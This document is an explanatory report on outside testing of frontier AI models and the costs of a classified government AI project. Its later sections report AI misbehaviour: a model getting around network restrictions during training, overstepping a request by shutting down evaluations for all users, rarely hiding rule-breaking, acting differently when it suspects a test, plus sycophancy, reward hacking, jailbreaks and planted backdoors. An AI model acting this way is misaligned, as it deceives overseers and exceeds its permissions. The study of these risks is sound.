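# Outside scrutiny of frontier AI and what a classified government project would lose

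## Outside testing of AI models, and what classification means

A handful of companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people outside those companies often find the models' faults. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. ChatGPT users, who needed only an account to use the model, noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

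Outside scrutiny means examination of a model by people who don't work for its developer and don't need the developer's permission to publish. A classified project is a state-run or state-controlled effort to build frontier AI whose models, methods and results are secret by law. Such a project would remove much of this scrutiny. How much depends on what outsiders can access today and how American secrecy law restricts information.

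### Who examines the models

The largest group is also the least organised. Users run into faults during ordinary work, journalists test models for stories, and academics probe them for publication. Hobbyists compete to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Others are paid to do the same work, which they call red-teaming, meaning attacking a system to find its faults before an enemy does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the organisations that specialise in testing safeguards this way.

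A smaller group works with the developers' cooperation. It includes METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits known for testing what AI agents can do unaided and whether models deceive, and more specialised evaluators such as SecureBio and Irregular. It also includes two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, and its testing grew less public that year.

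These evaluators are only partly outsiders in the sense above. According to Brundage and colleagues, they nearly always work under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate afresh each time, and the developer can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator on these terms may see more than a hobbyist does but be less free to report it. System cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release, sometimes mention an outside evaluator without naming it. Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment but does not usually name the assessors.

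### Kinds of access

What a tester can learn depends heavily on what the tester can touch. Four arrangements cover most of present practice. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Reasoning traces, or chain-of-thought, are the text that many models write for themselves before answering.)

| Kind of access | What the tester can do | Who usually has it |
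|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Anyone with an account |
| Fine-tuning through a paid interface | Train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing the weights | Customers, where the developer sells the service |
| Early access | Test a version before its release, mostly through a black-box interface | Evaluators whom the developer invites |
| Deep access | Examine weights, reasoning traces or training records, or query a version without safeguards | The developer's own staff and, rarely, a chosen evaluator |

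Most outside testing is black-box. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as the public. The survey rests partly on its authors' own experience, and several of them work for evaluators that want more access, so it reflects the testers' perspective. But the developers' own reports give little reason to doubt this finding.

Nobody can try every possible input, so the results of black-box testing depend on how cleverly the tester chooses them, and failing to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour). Testers also face practical problems when developers cap the number of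 queries, update a model halfway through a test, or swap in a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone. Testing whether a company would notice an attack spread over several accounts may also require breaking its terms of use.

Anyone can test a publicly available model without being granted special access. Other people can repeat the test the same day, and with many people testing, some can try things that no evaluator would have thought to put in a test plan. Brundage and colleagues, who propose deeper access, concede that assessments using only public information are inherently easier to scale.

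Fine-tuning lets a customer change the model itself, which can show how well its safeguards hold up. Papers classify this kind of access differently. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and internal documents, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats it as "grey-box" access, along with partial views of a model's internal states. For outside scrutiny, the category matters less than whether the developer sells fine-tuning to customers, because a critic who can't buy it has to ask the developer for it.

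Early access differs from other kinds of access in timing. An evaluator may see a model before its release and still see only inputs and outputs. Early access lets the developer fix faults before users encounter them, but Brundage and colleagues report that test windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

Deep access lets evaluators answer questions that the other kinds leave open. For example, when a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they can find out whether it knows how only by testing a version without the refusals. As of January 2026, by the same account, the deepest access that outside evaluators had received was interface-level testing, some internal documents, some reasoning traces, versions without refusals, a single staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Training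 data and model internals remained almost entirely closed. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can download the weights, though seldom the training records.

The same levels of access apply to investigations after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator or response team that arrives after the incident and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get deeper access. So even now, official standing alone is not enough to let an investigator inspect a model.

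### How classification works

Most American secrets rest on a presidential order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security:

- Confidential: damage.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Only an official with the proper authority may decide to classify information in the first place, and only if the government owns or controls the information, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall within a listed subject, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and projects relating to national security, which is a fair description of what a red-team report contains. A private company's model therefore cannot be classified today, however dangerous it may be, although a government agency's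 own report on that model can be. In a state-run project, the model, the training methods and the test results would all be eligible for classification. Officials would not need to rule on each document separately, because anyone who repeats classified information must carry the marking forward.

The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think improper. These protections mostly depend on insiders using them, because an outsider can request a review of a document only by describing it well enough for the agency to find it. Classification normally has an end date, but that date can be far off for a field where new models replace old ones within months. An official who cannot name an earlier date for release normally sets ten years and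 may set up to twenty-five, with exceptions beyond that.

A person needs three things to see classified information. The first is a clearance, which means the government has found the person eligible, usually after a background investigation. The second is a signed non-disclosure agreement, whose duties outlast the job. The third is a need-to-know, which means someone who already holds the information has judged that the person's official task requires it. In practice, much of the restriction comes from this last condition. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read a project's results on computer hacking, or even its results on biology if her task does not require them. Clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have a special skill, and many AI researchers are not American.

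Agencies use compartments to further restrict some classified information. Intelligence sources and methods fall under "sensitive compartmented information", which staff may read only in specially protected rooms called SCIFs. A special access program similarly has its own list of approved people and stricter rules than the classification level alone would require. Agency heads may create one only when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules are not enough. The Defense Department acknowledges some of its programs and keeps the existence of others secret. It must report on them to the defence committees of Congress, but in the most sensitive cases the Secretary may waive the written report and inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee.

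Nuclear secrets fall under a different and much stronger law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, carrying over a rule from 1946, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Such data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government reads the law as covering even data that a private citizen works out at home from published books. Restricted Data also has no automatic release date.

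The courts have never settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from open sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

No equivalent category exists for AI. Under the 2009 order, an academic who independently discovered a classified training method, or a classified fault in a commercial model, could publish the finding, because the government would neither own nor control it. If Congress wrote a "born secret" rule for AI, that academic might be breaking the law by writing it down. A classified project could keep its own work secret without such a rule. Proposing such a project is easily confused with proposing to silence everyone working on the subject,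 which would take a new statute.

### Who has proposed a state project, and whether one exists

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published his 165-page *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter on secrecy, *IV. The Project*, he expects the US government to take charge of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. He presents this chiefly as a forecast, though he also argues that no other approach would be adequate.

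He expects something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. AI companies, cloud providers and the state would form a joint venture, with the companies more or less volunteering to merge their efforts. It would still be a classified project in the sense used above, because the state would control it and its results would be secret. He also wants Congress to know about it, unlike the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

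The formal proposal followed in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as people across all kinds of mental work. The specific steps it listed were to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and money, and to give their supplies priority under defence procurement rules. Neither step concerns secrecy, so the secrecy has to be inferred from the comparison with the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites both the Commission and Aschenbrenner, and discusses what setting up and securing such a project would involve.

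A government can lead AI development without keeping it secret. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a national programme modelled on Apollo, the public, civilian-led effort that put people on the Moon. In late 2026 a demand for state ownership also came from the left, when Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called for expropriating the AI companies, which he regards as dangerous and increasingly entangled with the security state.

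As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that a classified project to build frontier AI exists in the United States. This doesn't prove that there isn't one, since an unacknowledged program would be designed to leave no such evidence. But everything the government has announced suggests that private companies build the models while officials try to coordinate and police them. Government offices do use commercial models on secret networks, but that is different from building a model in secret.

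The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force, but it is the body most easily mistaken for such a project because its name sounds like a laboratory's and its head is the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) states that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public-interest and religious groups, and operators of critical infrastructure. It must also report within 120 days, which is the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. The Force is also expected to look at how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump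 Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

The name reflects an order Trump gave five days earlier, which told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review (2026).

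The latest public step fits the same pattern. On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

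## The argument that a classified project would lose checks it needs

The argument against building advanced AI in secret applies even if insiders are careful and honest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made it in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He was writing about a company that hides its best system with the White House's knowledge, not a state-run project. But his reasoning depends on how few people a secret can include, so most of it carries over to a classified project.

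### How a few dozen people come to decide

Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he sees a good chance that someone will train one before the end of the decade. In 2025 he guessed that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and being shut down. Secrecy also becomes easier once the system does much of the research itself, because the project needs fewer staff.

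In a classified project, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest system can do. A few dozen of them would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and judging whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies had too many drawbacks. Kokotajlo describes one such remedy, a redesign that would probably let staff monitor the system's high-level thoughts but would take time and money and make the system weaker. He also describes the worry that a system that has behaved well so far may be pretending.

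Kokotajlo expects the White House to admit only a few experts because each one might leak, even though bringing in more is the obvious remedy. Insiders who disagree with the decisions also have little recourse. A President who already supports the project is likely to see an employee who goes public as a traitor, and he lacks the technical knowledge to judge the safety arguments himself.

Kokotajlo cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it was safe. The example could also be used to defend a classified project, since a small secret group got the answer right. But the physicists had well-tested equations, and no comparable laws connect a model's training to the goals it ends up with. Kokotajlo also points out that SpaceX's Starship rockets kept blowing up even though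 their engineers had known physics and detailed simulations to rely on.

A missed fault could be so harmful, on this account, because some faults would lead a system to hide them. Kokotajlo expects that staff could notice and fix most failures of alignment (the match between a system's goals and the ones its makers intended). But a single failure that the system tries to hide could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions. He thinks the most likely result of secrecy is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, added that such a system would itself have reasons to favour secrecy, and might persuade the few people who knew about it to abandon earlier promises of openness.

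A few dozen is a forecast, and a state project might exceed it. Aschenbrenner's version would have a few hundred researchers, but presumably most of them would be building the system rather than checking it, and need-to-know rules could keep those checking it from seeing each other's results.

### Opening the models without giving them away

Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view. He thought openness would set off a race that someone who cut corners on safety would win, and that the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now believes rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does, much as the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. And he now thinks even good people would be tempted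 to abuse that much power.

He had also thought of openness too simply. Between publishing a model's weights and hiding its existence there is a middle course, in which the public knows what the newest systems can do, scientists outside the project can study them, and terrorists still can't get the weights. To reach it, he proposes that companies, under government rules as well as voluntary commitments, should:

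- publish their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level of capability;
- let at least ten thousand external researchers query every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring, for red-teaming and alignment research;
- publish a safety case, meaning a written argument for why the system doesn't endanger the public, keep it current and invite comment;
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval.

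He is less confident in these measures than in the diagnosis. The access he describes is mostly black-box, but it would cover models that nobody outside the company can use today and reach far more people than any early-access scheme.

Kokotajlo estimates that outside scrutiny would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and the safety cases. Ten thousand researchers would outnumber thirty insiders by about 330 to 1, so the range is plausible as a headcount. It probably overstates the work done, because many outsiders would have other jobs and all of them would see less than the staff do. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same small and biased group would still make the decisions. Outsiders would only widen the discussion that informs those decisions.

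The number of researchers may become a less useful measure as AI systems do more of the research. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) argues that outside safety researchers need the best models as tools, not only as objects of study. Nardo estimates that if publicly available models trail the best internal ones by three to six months, the boost insiders get from AI assistance could grow from about twice what outsiders get to sixty times. The estimate assumes that AI progress keeps accelerating, and Nardo expects the underlying figures to overstate the gap, because they describe software research and outsiders often do other work. If the estimate is even roughly right, a secret project would leave outside researchers less able to study any AI system, including those they could still access. One commenter on Nardo's post expects most of the good safety work to come from outside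 the leading company when it matters most.

### Rival developers as examiners

Competing developers also check each other. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western developers into one project would leave fewer actors with the technical expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. A company can gain by scrutinising a competitor's system and by publishing safety research that makes it look more responsible. Forethought is particularly worried that a single project could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to a person or faction without anyone noticing. Officials could write checks into the project's rules, but they could later remove them without losing customers to a competitor.

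Forethought was asking about centralisation, which isn't the same as secrecy. If the state ran a classified project alongside the existing companies, the companies' experts would keep their independence but have no access to the state's model. If it merged the companies into the project, as Aschenbrenner expects, some of those experts would have access but would no longer be rivals with a reason to expose anything. Forethought also regards the overall effect of centralising as very unclear. It tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse, more because of the danger of concentrated power than because of undetected faults.

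### Numbers, independence and publicity

Secrecy could weaken checks on a model in three distinct ways. It reduces the number of examiners. It makes the remaining examiners more alike, since they share an employer and have passed the same vetting. It also removes the publicity that can force the people in charge to correct a fault.

Suppose a model has one serious flaw and each examiner has a 1% chance of finding it. If *n* examiners search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Now suppose the examiners think alike and have a 50% chance of sharing a blind spot that hides the flaw. This halves the chance of detection, which can't exceed 50% however many examiners search. Finally, suppose the same number of examiners come from ten groups that think differently, and each group has an independent 50% chance of such a blind spot.

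| Examiners | No shared blind spots | One like-minded group | Ten unlike groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 13% | 14% |
| 300 | 95% | 48% | 75% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | just under 50% | 98% |

The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Variety among examiners hardly helps when there are thirty of them, because they make too few attempts, but it almost doubles the chance of success when there are a thousand. A classified project that hired more checkers would therefore gain a good deal at first, then very little until it hired people of a different kind. That may be hard from inside the project. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post predicts that people with privileged access will choose successors who share their views.

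Someone also has to fix a flaw once it is found. If 300 independent examiners have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, but the people in charge have only an even chance of acting on a private report, the chance of a repair is about 48%. Hiring more examiners doesn't help if the same few people would dismiss the report each time.

### What the evidence from software shows

Research on software security suggests that finding more flaws depends on bringing in new people. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounties, programmes in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws. The number of flaws found rose with the number of participants to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many participants had about 2.1 times as many finds. But each participant's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme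 fell quickly. They favour the explanation that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits, finds the flaws that mix can find, and then finds few others. They advise organisations to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than retaining people who have already done well. A classified project with a fixed staff would instead rely on the same people, however talented, to keep finding flaws.

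The exponent is only a correlation across programmes. Companies with more software probably have more flaws and also attract more people to look for them, which would make newcomers seem more productive than they are. Attention is also limited. Discoveries declined after a programme's launch, and each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with at least one fewer report to each existing programme. Outside scrutiny of AI models may likewise shift to the newest ones.

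Access also does not guarantee that anyone looks in the right place. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in publicly available code for two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Ten thousand researchers with permission to query a model could similarly overlook a flaw.

The classic test of independence concerns N-version programming, a method in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer wins. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) collected 27 versions that programmers had written separately from one specification. Each version went through a million tests, as Ganssle recounts on his engineering blog, and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected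 the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Incompetence doesn't explain the result, since *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable.

The experiment covered a single programming problem, and writing a program is a different task from searching one for flaws. Still, it is good evidence that keeping teams apart doesn't make them think differently. Cheap AI-written code has led people to start experimenting with many versions of a program again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and a secret project short of human examiners could similarly run thousands of AI ones. But copies of one model would probably share most of their blind spots, so they would add far less than their number suggests.

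Web browsers allow a more direct comparison of insiders with outsiders, because their makers record who reported each security flaw. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, sorted 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. They also reported significantly different types of flaw from the internal teams, and in different parts of the browser. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions in general use, compared with 50% of internal reports.

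In the browser versions in general use, only about 9% of flaws had a second, independent finder. The true overlap is probably larger, because developers fix many flaws within days and usually pay only the first person to report one, so later finders have little chance or reason to report it. Even so, the browser records support the idea that outsiders add a different kind of search. But outsiders' reports differed from the flaws attackers actually exploited in severity and in the versions affected, although Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 exploited flaws across both browsers. The comparison with AI is also limited, because outsiders can read a browser's source code, whereas most outside testing of AI models is black-box.

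There is less evidence that publicity gets flaws fixed. Maillart and colleagues describe how independent researchers forced software owners to acknowledge and fix flaws by publishing them in full, though it later became usual to give the owner time to prepare a fix first. The paper recounts this as background and doesn't measure how much difference publication made. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is also consistent with public pressure leading to a fix. Such pressure depends on the finder being free to publish, and a cleared employee who published a classified flaw could face prosecution.

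Secretive institutions can still use some outside scrutiny. The Pentagon, for example, announced its first bug bounty in March 2016. But Maillart and colleagues note that private programmes shrink their pool of participants by selecting who can join. A classified project would have to select very strictly.

### Objections about rivals and misuse

The most specific criticism of Kokotajlo's proposal came from a LessWrong commenter, who argued that publishing scores, giving researchers access and letting employees talk freely would reveal a great deal to other American companies and to developers of open models. Competitors would learn which research directions work, find it easier to raise money, and could train their own models on the leader's outputs. This objection holds even if, as Kokotajlo argues, the Chinese government will find out anyway, because American companies presumably don't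 spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

The reply was that this explains why no company would open up alone, but is less relevant to a rule that bound all of them. It would then matter whether a closer race made companies spend less on safety, and whether that loss outweighed the benefit of more people knowing. The replier also suspected that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while the public, lacking credible sources, can dismiss it as hype. The critic still saw a risk that careful companies would end up helping reckless ones, and put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall at 2% to 20%. But the critic didn't think either point was very strong.

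If the government had merged the American companies into a state project, the worry would be that publication helps foreign competitors, since there would be no domestic ones. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese spying will uncover most of what he wants published anyway. If that prediction is wrong, his proposal has much greater downsides.

Another commenter doubted that publicity would do much about the concentration of power, because whoever sets the system's goals would hold the power anyway, and no existing institution could reliably turn a whole population's wishes into those goals. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the argument about finding faults, because an outsider can report a flaw without having any say in what the system is for.

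The first commenter raised the risk of misuse, noting that companies don't share "helpful-only" models, versions that lack the usual refusals, even with academics. Defenders of the proposal answered that ten thousand known researchers are far fewer than the general public, and that companies could monitor them with automatic filters like those already used on their products. The critic largely accepted this, and suggested limiting each researcher's use of the model and having people, with AI help, audit about 0.1% of the transcripts. If the transcripts were picked at random, the audit would have only a one in a thousand chance of catching a single malicious conversation, so detection would depend mostly on the filters. The defender who thought misuse a minor worry at this scale made an exception for biology, where one successful misuse could do the most harm.

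## The argument that secrecy is worth its cost

The case for secrecy also starts from the risk of misuse. Someone who can query a model to find its faults can also query it for help with an attack, and a developer often can't tell the difference. If the model is dangerous enough, keeping it away from attackers may justify losing some criticism. Most writers who favour a closed project want protection against thieves and foreign spies, and accept secrecy as part of that protection.

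### The model that Anthropic held back

A private company reached a similar conclusion. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, although its safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason. In testing, the model worked without human help to find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

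Some independent observers agreed with the decision, including the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could have used the model. He contrasted Mythos with GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI delayed out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless. The GPT-2 case shows that a developer can also overestimate the danger of release.

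About 50 partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival AI developer, among the first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

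The 10,000 figure comes from the partners' own counts, but there is a better check on Anthropic's separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and that maintainers had patched 75 of them by May 22. An attacker with the same model might have found and used the other 455. The true number of unpatched flaws was probably lower, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also expected many more patches within the usual 90 days. Still, the backlog is good evidence that immediate public access would have helped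 attackers.

Restricting a model's release is still very different from classifying it. The public knew that Mythos Preview existed, what it could do and why they couldn't use it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages, UK AISI reported results from its own tests, and academics measured the model's ability to write attacks. Restricted release therefore allowed some outside findings, but most concerned flaws in other software or the model's skill at exploiting them. Partners who could use the model only for cybersecurity had little chance of discovering, say, that it gave bad medical advice.

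Restricting access to a model also gives only temporary protection. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools to defend themselves. A classified project would face the same deadline unless the state also stopped other developers from releasing comparable models.

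A classified project might also share less with defenders. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could in theory have used the software flaws itself. A government with its own hackers would have more reason to do that, and a classified project could keep the flaws for attacks without telling the software's makers.

### Protecting weights and methods from other states

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that security alone is reason enough for a government project. He thinks a private company probably couldn't keep its weights safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would take help from American intelligence agencies and physical security that only the government can provide. He considers this protection necessary for safety as well as military advantage, because the developer's precautions no longer protect anyone once a less careful state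 has stolen the weights.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris make a more detailed case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which they interviewed more than 100 specialists. Researchers at leading AI companies told them that a single insight about training methods could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If so, the project must control what its staff say as well as guard the weights. The Harrises add that only agencies with secret intelligence and experience of attacking such targets can find the worst weaknesses in a data centre. A former Israeli cyber operative warned them that a foreign state could tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor that would give it control of an apparently successful American system.

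Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version blacks out several passages, including parts of its recommendations. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. He said that security staff and managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. His account supports tighter security, but it also supports outside scrutiny, since private reports within the company did not get the flaws fixed.

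Critics of secrecy reply with Kokotajlo's point that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A large AI project would be even harder to conceal because it would use so much energy, and everyone the Harrises asked agreed that China would know about it. But a rival can know where a data centre is without knowing how to train the model inside it. Supporters of a closed project can also cite the Soviet example as a reason for better security.

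Kokotajlo's compromise would keep the weights secure while giving outsiders test results and access to the models, though some information would leak to competitors. Anthropic tried a smaller compromise with its risk report on Mythos Preview. It redacted parts of the public version and committed to showing the redacted text to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

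The project would also lose some of its researchers under strict security. One senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at leading AI companies were born abroad. The Harrises accept that vetting would trade talent for security, and suggest expanding a scheme that lets American national laboratories hire foreigners. They also want the project to be as transparent as security allows, partly because public oversight would make it more credible to allies than a Chinese project.

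### What insiders can see

People with deep access can find faults that ordinary users can't see. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a possible test. A black-box tester would have seen only its good behaviour and couldn't have known whether it would behave the same way outside a test.

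Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In about one in 10,000 training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. By contrast, a small trial with outside partners produced no reports of serious misbehaviour.

But a developer's staff have deep access whether or not their project is secret. The public knows about these findings because Anthropic published them, and a classified project could keep similar findings secret.

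Insiders also missed a good deal at first. Before letting its staff use an early version of the model widely in February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review in which a small group ran about a dozen kinds of test and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, as staff used the model under monitoring. In one case a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic says that the worst behaviours were rare, and that giving only a few people access during the review limited the range of situations they tried.

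Finding rare misbehavior requires checking a large number of transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups, in which an early version of the model broke a rule and hid it, in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, a team that checks 100,000 transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. It would need to check about three million to have a 95% chance.

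Employees exposed this behaviour, so the episode is evidence for the value of wide use rather than of outsiders in particular. A classified project with thousands of users might find the same faults, though one that showed each model to only a few dozen people probably wouldn't.

### Consumer faults and grave risks

Some faults matter mainly because the model is a mass-market product. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth, does more damage when millions of people talk to the model every day. Anthropic judged that the limited release of Mythos Preview significantly reduced the risks of sycophancy, manipulation and misuse. It put its tests of user wellbeing and political bias in an appendix.

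In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises describe most current techniques for controlling AI as brand protection, such as stopping a model from saying something controversial, and don't expect these techniques to work on superintelligence. Ordinary users are also badly placed to find the most serious dangers, such as a model's hidden knowledge of biological weapons or its misbehaviour inside the developer's own systems.

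The objection to this argument is that small faults can be early signs of large ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests watching how hard it is to fix deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its makers intended. If these problems persist as models improve, that is evidence that more powerful systems will be hard to align. People without special access can study at least some of these problems.

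The US government has treated a reported fault in a commercial product as a national security matter. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. It objected that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

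If Anthropic was right, officials had overestimated a minor finding. If the government was right, the jailbreak exposed a danger that thousands of hours of testing before launch had missed. Anthropic could at least dispute the decision in public, but a contractor on a classified project might not be allowed to.

### Time to be careful

A state project wouldn't have to attract customers or beat other American companies to market. Aschenbrenner thinks competition could push private developers to race through the most dangerous period, when it would be safer to give up some of their lead to work on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. The Harrises add that companies have little commercial reason to fund research on controlling superintelligence, so the government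 would have to pay for much of it.

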